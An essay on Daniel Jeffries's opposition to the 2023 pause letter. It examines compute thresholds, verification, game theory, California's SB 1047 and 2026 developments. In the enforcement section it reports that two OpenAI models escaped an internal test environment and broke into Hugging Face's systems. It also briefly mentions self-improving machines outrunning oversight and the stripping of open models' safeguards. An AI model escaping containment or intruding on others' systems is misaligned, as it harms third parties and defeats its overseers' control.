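# Daniel Jeffries's opposition to the March 2023 AI pause letter

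## The pause letter and Daniel Jeffries's record on slowing AI

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest model, eight days earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter, and its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, organised it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

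Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer who had just left a senior post at Stability AI, opposes slowing AI down. The argument attributed to him is that nobody could have enforced the pause, that it would have helped rival states and incumbents (companies already leading the market), and that it rested on speculative risk. He makes only part of this argument in his published statements.

### What the signatories wanted

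A model such as GPT-4 begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During a training run, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust the numbers after each mistake, until it predicts text well. People start using the model only after training. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and often use it as a rough measure of how capable the finished model is.

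The proposed pause applied only to training models stronger than GPT-4. OpenAI could keep selling access to GPT-4, and its customers could keep building products with it. Laboratories could also train new models at or below GPT-4's level. But the letter doesn't define that level, in training compute or any other measure, so each laboratory would have had to predict for itself whether a planned model would be stronger.

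The pause had to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and joined by "all key actors", a phrase the signatories did not define. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, or compulsory halt. On a plain reading, one large laboratory's refusal to join would have been enough to trigger the call for a moratorium, because the pause would not have covered all the key actors.

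Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing whether developers followed them. The signatories said that a system that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for criminal conviction. They said they did not want a halt to AI development in general. Research would turn to making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* repeated that the pause concerned only frontier training runs by the largest developers.

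The letter also listed policies for AI developers to work out with governments. These included new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Nobody could build all that in six months, as the institute's staff conceded in the FAQs. They defended the pause partly as a way to gather political will for the slower work.

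The signatories gave their reasons for a pause mostly as questions. They asked whether to let machines flood public debate with propaganda, whether to automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and unemployment are familiar problems on a larger scale. Replacement by machines and loss of control are existential risks, meaning they could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. A critic who calls the letter speculative therefore needs to say which of these fears he means.

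Two other points in the letter are relevant to what Jeffries later wrote. The signatories cited OpenAI's statement that it might at some point become important to get independent review before training and to limit the growth of compute, and they said that point had come. They also gave examples to show that societies can hold back a dangerous technology: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful to study them.

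### Who signed

The letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, when Kahn (2023) covered it for Fortune on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800. The institute's 5 May copy of the letter shows 27,565 signatures, and by September The Guardian (2023) put the total above 30,000.

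The signatories who drew attention came largely from universities. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the main prize in computer science); Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel Prizes the following year. A few researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, but no chief executive from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, three of the laboratories whose participation a pause most needed.

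The pause letter's footnotes cite research on the present-day harms of language models alongside books about superintelligent machines. Four of the experts cited told Reuters they were concerned about the letter. Its opponents therefore included people who took the dangers of AI seriously, but their objections differed from Jeffries's.

Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He said their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

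### Jeffries and Stability AI

Jeffries came to AI through software infrastructure. According to *Dan Jeffries*, a short biography from the AI podcast TWIML AI, he worked at the open-source software company Red Hat (open-source code is code anyone may read, change and reuse) and at the data company Pachyderm, in jobs from engineering to marketing. He is managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, which AI Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Alliance* (2026) describes as a community of engineers and organisations, founded in 2021, that maps the tools used to build AI. He is also the founder and chief executive of Kentauros AI.

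Jeffries is an essayist who writes Future History, a newsletter on the past and future of technology. Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries* presents one of his series as an answer to the gloom of the television drama *Black Mirror*.

Jeffries's job at Stability AI connects him to the letter. He announced in September 2022 that he was joining the company. Biographies give his title as chief intelligence officer, while *Leadership Changes Shake Stability AI as Research Head and COO Resign*, an unsigned news summary, gives it as chief information officer. Stability AI was known for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. Anyone can download an open-weight model's learned parameters, run them on their own machine and modify them. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, which is why its defenders and critics care so much about release rules.

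Stability AI's chief executive, Mostaque, signed the letter, but Jeffries had left the company before the date on it, so Mostaque's signature is no guide to what Jeffries thought. Jeffries was the guest at O'Reilly's live online event *What's New in AI* on 20 March 2023. The host, the analyst George Anadiotis, recalled in HackerNoon's *What's New in AI* that Jeffries had resigned a few days before the event.

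Anadiotis reports that Jeffries explained his departure from Stability AI as a divergence over the way forward. According to the unsigned summary, he left to take a sabbatical after 25 years of unbroken work and then start his own venture. Both may be true, and neither reason concerns pausing AI. Anadiotis comes closest to a specific cause in a passage on business models, where Jeffries complained about companies that train models without a product in mind, though Anadiotis adds that he was not referring to Stability AI in particular.

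### What Jeffries has put on record

No direct reply by Jeffries to the letter has surfaced. If he wrote one in the spring of 2023, it was most likely on his X (then Twitter) or Medium account. His available statements, from before and after the letter, address AI in general, one bill, and the downsides of caution.

The earliest statement on slowing AI that may be Jeffries's is "Let's Speed Up AI", an essay of some 5,000 words that was in circulation by early February 2023, about six weeks before the letter. Arnold (2023) summarises and quotes it in *An Interesting View of AI Deployment* but does not name its author. "Let's Speed Up AI" responds to an article that called for slower AI, and argues that wide and rapid use would bring out both the applications and the controls. Jeffries may well have written it, since the passage Arnold quotes, which rejects the idea that people can imagine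 every problem before it happens, is very close to what Jeffries told Anadiotis on 20 March. The similarity is not enough to confirm that he wrote it.

The March conversation is stronger evidence, and it took place two days before the date on the letter. Anadiotis calls Jeffries's position "laissez faire". Jeffries held that nobody can really foresee what will go wrong with AI, so the only way to deal with the problems is to deploy the systems, watch what happens and then apply remedies. Bad actors would face punishment. The signatories wanted nobody to develop powerful systems until there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. If Jeffries is right that such confidence cannot come before deployment, waiting could never meet the letter's condition. But his method fails if even one kind of harm leaves no chance to apply a remedy, which is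 the case that most worried the signatories.

In the same conversation, Jeffries, who had worked in the AI industry, said that models like Stable Diffusion were part of the reason OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did, because the company did not want to fall behind. He offered this as a sign of how much Stable Diffusion had mattered, but it also describes the race that the letter's signatories wanted to interrupt, and it fits oddly with his optimism.

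The next dated item in the record is from 26 May 2024, when Jeffries published a long post on X against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models. He charged that it would reserve advanced AI for a small group of companies and destroy open-source AI, all for what he called a fantasy that AI will kill everyone. His argument resembles the common complaint of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, but he blamed a safety nonprofit for the bill rather than the firms he thought would gain from it. SB 1047 was not a pause, but he objected to its oversight agency and the liability it would place on developers, and the letter's list of policies includes both a regulator and liability. To that extent, the post shows what he thinks of the policies meant to accompany the pause.

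In 2025 he turned to history in "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine: The High Cost of Luddite Policies", an issue of his newsletter from around August. It opens with the same imagined, more advanced 2025 as "Technophobia has a body count", his essay on the site Freethink, and the two are evidently versions of one piece. The Freethink essay lists the benefits that he believes people lost when activists and governments held back nuclear power, stem-cell research and genetically modified crops. He mentions AI only briefly, to warn against restrictive laws born of "fantasy fears". He cites President George W. Bush's freeze on federal money for new embryonic stem-cell lines as proof of the harm done by stopping research, whereas the signatories had cited restrictions in biology as proof that society can stop.

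"If We Build It, Everyone Lives" followed around October 2025. Its title reverses that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published the month before, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Soares had signed the pause letter. In the opening lines, which Reletter's newsletter directory reproduces in its entry for *Future History*, Jeffries describes the kind of person who can "see a miracle and call it a monster".

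Set against the three strands of the case, the record looks like this:

| Date | Statement | Subject | Strand it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 8 February 2023 | "Let's Speed Up AI" (authorship unconfirmed) | Reply to an article urging slower AI | Speculative risk |
| 20 March 2023 | Conversation with Anadiotis | Generative AI and how to handle its harms | Speculative risk, indirectly: nobody can foresee the harms |
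| 26 May 2024 | Post on X | California's SB 1047 | Help for incumbents; speculative risk |
| About August 2025 | "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine" and its Freethink version | What past restrictions on technology cost | Speculative risk |
| About October 2025 | "If We Build It, Everyone Lives" | Optimism about AI against predictions of doom | Speculative risk |

Jeffries does not argue in these statements that a pause would be impossible to enforce. He twice comes close to arguing that slowing AI would benefit rival states. He accused the backers of SB 1047 of trying to crush American innovation, but named no country that would profit. In the Freethink essay, he writes that many American biologists moved to Singapore or Britain after the stem-cell freeze. This resembles the argument about rivals, since work that one government restricts can move to another country, but he applies it to biology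 and draws no lesson from it about AI and China. Other people made both arguments in 2023, and the arguments have to be judged on those versions.

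## Whether a pause could have been enforced

The fullest argument that nobody could have enforced a pause appeared soon after the letter in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. It argued that a US moratorium would be legally doubtful, impossible to enforce and easy to get around.

To enforce a pause, somebody has to define which training runs it covers, find out when a laboratory starts a forbidden one, have the power to stop it, and decide when the pause ends.

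### Drawing the line

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4." The Brookings author asked what metric would capture a system's size, who would measure it, and whether anyone could write such a rule without loopholes. It was also unclear whether a moratorium would cover research into techniques that make powerful AI possible with less training.

In the Future of Life Institute's FAQs, its staff suggested that a pause could apply to runs above a threshold of training compute. Developers can follow such a rule because they have to plan a run's size before they reserve the chips. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods.

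As an illustration, suppose governments had set the line at 2×10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates are close to that figure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a model equal to GPT-4 would need this much compute after t months:

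C(t) = 2×10²⁵ × 2^(−t/8)

That gives about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP after six months and 2.5×10²⁴ after two years, both below the threshold. Laboratories could also surpass GPT-4 without crossing the threshold. After six months, a model trained with exactly 2×10²⁵ FLOP would perform as well as one trained with 1.7 times as much compute at the start of the pause. After two years, it would perform as well as one trained with eight times as much.

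The eight-month figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, and several newer estimates are faster. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses data on how long a task AI systems can complete to estimate that the compute needed falls about 3.5-fold per year, though part of the calculation rests on only two families of models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the fall at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate, about 60-fold a year, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares works.

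| Yearly fall in compute needed | GPT-4 equivalent after six months (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 1.5×10²⁵ | 6.1×10²⁴ |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 1.2×10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁴ |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1×10²⁵ | 1.6×10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 2.6×10²⁴ | 5.6×10²¹ |

The 60-fold rate describes how quickly it gets cheaper to match an existing model's ability. It is less useful for estimating how far a laboratory could advance beyond GPT-4 while staying under the limit.

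On most of these estimates, a fixed compute cap would have worked tolerably well for six months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold in six months, and a cap would have stopped that growth. Ho and colleagues found that extra compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had, so the cap would have restricted the larger source of improvement.

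A longer moratorium is much harder to define this way. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that limits on compute would no longer work if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model. Regulators could not just lower the threshold on a schedule either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. If progress comes in jumps like these, a smooth halving time is only an average, and the threshold could be about right for years and then suddenly far too high.

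Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a limit on training compute doesn't restrict.

### Finding a forbidden run

When the letter appeared, Kahn pointed out that it asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. The Brookings author thought the US government lacked the staff and technical means to check. The government would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and it had no easy way to identify which ones to ask. Without a whistleblower, a violation would be nearly impossible to detect. Inspectors can track a nuclear weapons programme because uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few other uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses.

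The comparison with uranium works for AI in general, but less well for the training runs the letter was about. Those runs needed thousands of specialised chips, and the Future of Life Institute stressed that very few organisations could manage one. Epoch AI's records support this. The first model it estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold in the illustration, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. A regulator in 2023 would have had few sites to watch. Whistleblowers are also a bigger exception than the Brookings author allowed, since a large laboratory would have to keep many employees quiet.

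By 2026 that list was longer and the sites were much bigger. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete those 20 runs in a month. One GPT-4-sized run would therefore take less than 5% of the site's monthly capacity. An inspector who knew where the building was would still have to find out what its chips were computing. Epoch AI expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, so each would take less than 0.5% of its monthly capacity.

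*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the verification of limits on AI, assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months. On that assumption, governments that took two years to negotiate an agreement would have sixteen times as much hardware to account for as when they started.

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, criticised the habit of treating a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous project, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). By her reasoning, a pause that caught most of the large training runs would still have slowed the field. Her argument is a good one if the aim is to buy time, but it helps less if a single hidden run could be catastrophic, or if suspicion of one is enough to make everyone else restart.

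### Who could have ordered a stop

According to the Brookings commentary, no federal or state body had clear legal authority to halt the training of large models. The Federal Trade Commission exists to prevent unfair business practices and unfair methods of competition, so ordering competitors to stop and restart together would have contradicted its mission. Congress has broad power over commerce, but even a statute would have faced an immediate court challenge. The author saw a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data.

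Enforcement was the weakest part of the six-month pause plan. Congress could have passed a law, but drafting it and defending it in court would probably have taken longer than the pause. When the six months ran out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed. Any US order would also have applied only within the United States, and Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* predicted that China would not join.

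On 12 June 2026, three years after the letter, the US government used its existing export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI then had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. In 2023, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow the release of AI if they wanted to.

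In all these cases governments controlled the release of models, whereas the letter's signatories had wanted to stop training. Anthropic had already trained its two models, and the order left it free to train others. Release is also far easier to police than training, because customers notice at once when a model disappears or comes back, while nobody outside the company sees a training run.

Controls on release also don't cover models that a company keeps for itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, one of the two was a research prototype that it never meant to release. Nolan adds that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. This is a problem for any scheme based on self-reporting,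 because developers may not notice an incident in time to report it.

### Restraint without an enforcer

Grace questioned whether a slowdown needs one powerful enforcer. Researchers could refuse certain work, laboratories could agree on conditions for stopping, and governments could limit the supply of chips. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or for ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have largely avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

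These precedents show that restraint is common, but they don't all apply to AI in 2023. The drug regulator could block vaccine trials because it already had authority over them, but no agency had that authority over training runs. China punished the gene-editing scientist only after the babies were born, and punishment after the fact is too late for a technology whose worst outcome is irreversible.

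Her other argument concerns incentives. Suppose two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. This is an arms race, and a pause between such players would need an enforcer strong enough to stop both.

Grace then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either player builds, in which case each player loses ten units. If both hold back, each gets 0. A player who builds alone now expects −1, and one who holds back while the other builds expects −10. If both build, each expects −6. Each player does best by copying the other, so a pause can hold once each is confident that the other has stopped, which requires good inspection more than punishment.

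The result depends heavily on the probability of destruction, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, so a player gains by breaking the pause whenever p is below 45%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. At 5%, a player gains 8 units by breaking the pause, and the game is an arms race again. Grace says the payoffs are made up and that human extinction would be a loss far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If a player counts extinction as a loss more than 17 times the prize, holding back is better even at 5%, provided the other player also holds back. How much policing a pause needs therefore depends on how dangerous the participants think AI is, and on whether they weigh the loss to everyone or only to themselves.

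### Deciding when to lift it

The author at Brookings expected a fight as the six months ran out, with some people wanting an extension, others a full restart, and others new rules. Meanwhile, companies would be unable to plan their hiring, research or products.

The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model. Biologists had halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference scientists and government experts agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to carry out the rest safely. The halt ended because these rules replaced it. The pause letter's signatories wanted safety protocols to replace the pause in the same way, but they set an end date without saying what should happen if the protocols weren't ready by then.

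In October 2025 the institute published a new statement that set conditions instead of an end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The conditions remove the arbitrary deadline, but somebody has to judge when the consensus is broad enough, and opponents could dispute that indefinitely. The prohibition could also last for years, and a compute threshold becomes less effective the longer it is in place.

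Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that the statement gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had defended the 2023 letter on similar grounds in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, valuing the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent for later cooperation.

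### What the laboratories did

No laboratory paused. A day after the news broke, Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. The institute had guessed in its FAQs that the companies would privately welcome a pause and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure to compete. They made no such commitment, which Max Tegmark blamed on the race to the bottom between them.

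The letter's failure is good evidence against a voluntary pause but poor evidence about a compulsory one, because no government ordered the companies to stop. Critics who take it as proof that a pause was unenforceable confuse declining a request with evading an order. Still, the means to compel a pause were missing, as Aguirre conceded in September 2023 when he told the Future of Life Institute that the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI did not yet exist.

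Voluntary restraint had not become any easier by 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. OpenAI had pledged to stop development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its own safety policy, but a company that makes such a pledge also decides when it applies. Nolan reports that several outside experts told Fortune the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold, and that OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. OpenAI did shut down the prototype and restrict access to it.

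On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduced it, with 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone and the world lacks the means to do it together. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

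The signatories agreed with many of the facts the Brookings author had set out three years earlier, but they thought governments should build the missing tools. Ball, who had criticised the 2025 statement for its lack of detail, signed this one as an OpenAI employee and said that failing to plan for a slowdown would be negligent. He thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start domestically, with more openness about frontier training and the models companies use internally. Another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, warned of antitrust problems, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

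Soares thought the statement was too soft. He doubted that security measures or oversight could contain machines that were already improving themselves. If he was right, any useful restraint would have to take effect before that point.

Governments that wait to start on inspections may have little time to set them up. In the full-speed scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of a scale that ends with systems better than top human experts in every scientific field, and about three months to cover the second half. A government that waited until the halfway point would have about three months to design, negotiate and install inspections.

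## Whether a pause would have helped leading companies and rival countries

Critics of the letter often claimed that a pause would both protect the leading companies and let foreign rivals overtake them. In *The AI 'Pause' Proposal Is Deceptive and Alarmingly Hazardous*, the technology investor Peter Vessenes (2023) wrote that a pause would help OpenAI and its allies extend their lead, and that independent laboratories and foreign rivals would carry on regardless. These predictions don't fit together well, because laboratories that kept working while OpenAI paused would gain on it.

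Some simple arithmetic separates the two claims. Suppose the leader is L months ahead when a pause of P months begins. During the pause the leader still makes some progress through permitted work, at a fraction r of its normal pace, while a rival progresses at a fraction s. If their normal paces are equal, the lead afterwards, in months, is:

L + (r − s) × P

The pause helps the leader if r is larger than s, and the rival if s is larger than r.

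### OpenAI and its competitors

Vessenes compared the letter to an imaginary one from 1997 in which Microsoft and Dell ask for a six-month halt to new browsers and e-commerce sites. That halt would have kept newcomers out of the market while the incumbents went on selling. The pause would have given OpenAI part of the same advantage, since it could have kept selling GPT-4 while no competitor trained anything better. But competitors could still have trained models up to GPT-4's level, which OpenAI had already reached, so the limit would have held OpenAI back first.

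The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis attacked the letter in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* on 30 March 2023. He thought it targeted OpenAI and gave other companies, many of which employed signatories, time to catch up. He argued that if the drafters had mainly wanted to reduce risk, they could have set the limit far below GPT-4 and stopped those companies too.

Spinellis is more convincing about the six months of the pause itself. If OpenAI had been a year ahead and had kept up a quarter of its normal pace while competitors worked at full speed, its lead would have shrunk to seven and a half months. Vessenes would be right only if OpenAI had gained more from the pause than its competitors did, perhaps by turning six months of sales into a lasting advantage. OpenAI could also have bought chips and designed its next model, then started training the day the pause ended. The letter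 didn't forbid any of that, but competitors could have done the same.

### The rules that were meant to follow

The argument about incumbents is stronger when applied to the permanent rules the signatories wanted. Large companies can benefit from such rules even without regulatory capture, because auditors and lawyers cost a developer roughly the same whatever the size of its training run. A hypothetical $5 million compliance programme would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million run but only 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run. Liability is a particular problem for open-weight developers, who can't recall a released model. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard warned that strict licensing of models would concentrate power and probably fail to make anyone safer.

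Jeffries made his fullest argument of this kind in his May 2024 post on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. He expected the bill to leave advanced AI to a few companies under a special agency, and argued that its shutdown and liability clauses would destroy open-source AI.

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. Jeffries called this a remote kill switch and a de facto ban on advanced open-source models, since no developer can switch off copies on strangers' computers. His reading was reasonable, because the definition he quoted covered all copies on devices in the possession of "a person" without specifying which person. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) maintains that the early versions unambiguously required developer control, but that is hard to reconcile with this wording.

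The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied at a town hall that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he promised amendments to make this clear. Ten days after Jeffries's post, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had a new definition that named developers and operators of computing clusters, and exempted models released under a standard licence open to anyone. Another draft later that month made the point unclear again. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that draft in *SB 1047* (2024) and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. The final text settled the matter by limiting shutdown to models "controlled by a developer".

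Jeffries was less accurate about liability. He quoted a clause that defines which capabilities developers have to look for, including dangerous ones that appear only after outside experts fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). He took this to mean that the original developer would be liable for what other people did to the model, but the clause doesn't assign liability.

His worry had a better basis in the bill's requirement that developers put reasonable safeguards in place against other people using their model to build one that caused catastrophic harm. In the version Jeffries read, a modified model counted as a derivative of the original no matter how much someone had changed it. The Brookings commentary, which mostly argues against the bill's critics, lists this as a real flaw. Even so, the attorney general could sue only over a breach of the developer's duties. Those duties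 concerned disasters such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks costing at least $500 million, which is narrower than the liability for "any misuse or crime" that Jeffries described.

The changes after his post went a long way towards meeting his objections:

| Provision | 16 May 2024, the text Jeffries read | 5 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or expected to perform as well as such a model from 2024 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in compute | The same, plus large fine-tunes of covered models |
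| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Those held by "a person" | Those held by the developer or a computing cluster operator; standard open licences exempt | Those the developer controls |
| When a modified model stops being a derivative | Never, unless trained independently | After fine-tuning with over 25% of the original compute | After fine-tuning with at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP, costing over $10 million |
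| Maximum civil penalty, first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of training compute | The same, but only after harm or an imminent threat |

The first row matters most for his claim about a small group of companies. The May definition would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP four years later. Smaller firms would eventually have come under the bill, but the $100 million floor prevented that.

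SB 1047 never included a licence to build AI. Wiener said he had rejected proposals for one because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train. After June, the bill could burden small firms mainly by discouraging the open releases they build on. Ben Brooks made this argument in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) while he was head of public policy at Stability AI, Jeffries's former employer.

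The final text, which the California Legislature passed in late August, still posed some danger to open releases because it required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. The Brookings commentary concedes that a jury might find an unrestricted release of a dangerous model careless, since determined users can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Jeffries also dismissed the bill's advisory committee on open source as no protection at all, and he had a point. In the June text, the committee could write guidelines for models without hazardous capabilities and advise on incentives and future policy, but it could not exempt an open model from the bill's duties.

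Large companies did not behave as if the bill would protect them. The trade association TechNet opposed it, and so did the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back. Anthropic asked for the amendment that stopped the attorney general from suing before harm had occurred or was imminent, and Wiener accepted it. The amendment was a result of industry influence, but it weakened enforcement against everyone the bill covered and raised no new barrier to entry. A rule can still favour companies that oppose it, so their opposition is better evidence of who was behind the bill than of who would have gained from it.

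The sponsors also had an answer to Jeffries's general preference for deploying AI first and punishing abuse afterwards. Ari Kagan, who represented one of them at the town hall, said that prosecution comes too late for some risks. Using AI for mass murder is already illegal, he said, but that will not deter a terrorist organisation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly for a reason close to the reverse of Jeffries's (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He shared the concern about curtailing innovation but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then convened an expert working group, and Wiener introduced SB 53, which also dealt with large developers,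 in 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, records that the state Senate had passed the bill 37–0.

Later calls for restraint have also raised suspicion of the leading companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June 2026 Anthropic urged laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is a reason to scrutinize the proposal, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic would profit from a pause that also bound it. The leading companies also don't all want the same rules. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a letter against US limits on open models, which Microsoft posted on its website;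 Anthropic did not sign it.

Jeffries supports some regulation. In an interview with Sanjay Puri, he described autonomous weapons as needing rules, though governments tend to exempt them. According to the episode summary, Regulating AI's *A Vision for a Balanced AI Future*, he also advocated rules specific to each industry and use, and urged policymakers to concentrate on real-world problems. He again raised regulatory capture and the need to prevent AI monopolies. This puts him closer to critics who would regulate how people use AI than to those who want no rules. A limit on training compute fits badly with that approach because it applies before anyone knows how a model will be used.

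### Rival countries

Jeffries told Puri that he doubted a global consensus on AI regulation was feasible. That doubt is one premise of the argument that China would gain from a pause, though Jeffries did not make that argument to Puri. The other premises concern the size of the American lead and how much Chinese laboratories depended on American work.

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute replied to the worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. A signatory commenting on the *FLI open letter* thread on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the American industry was probably years ahead. If American laboratories had made no progress for six months while Chinese ones continued at full speed, a two-year lead would have shrunk to 18 months, but a four-month lead would have disappeared and left China two months ahead. The institute's reply therefore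 works for a short pause and a large lead, but it offers little reassurance about a moratorium lasting years.

The signatories had asked all key actors to pause. If Chinese laboratories had joined, they would have gained no special advantage, so the argument that a pause would have helped China applies only if the United States paused alone. That could easily have happened under a moratorium ordered by the US government.

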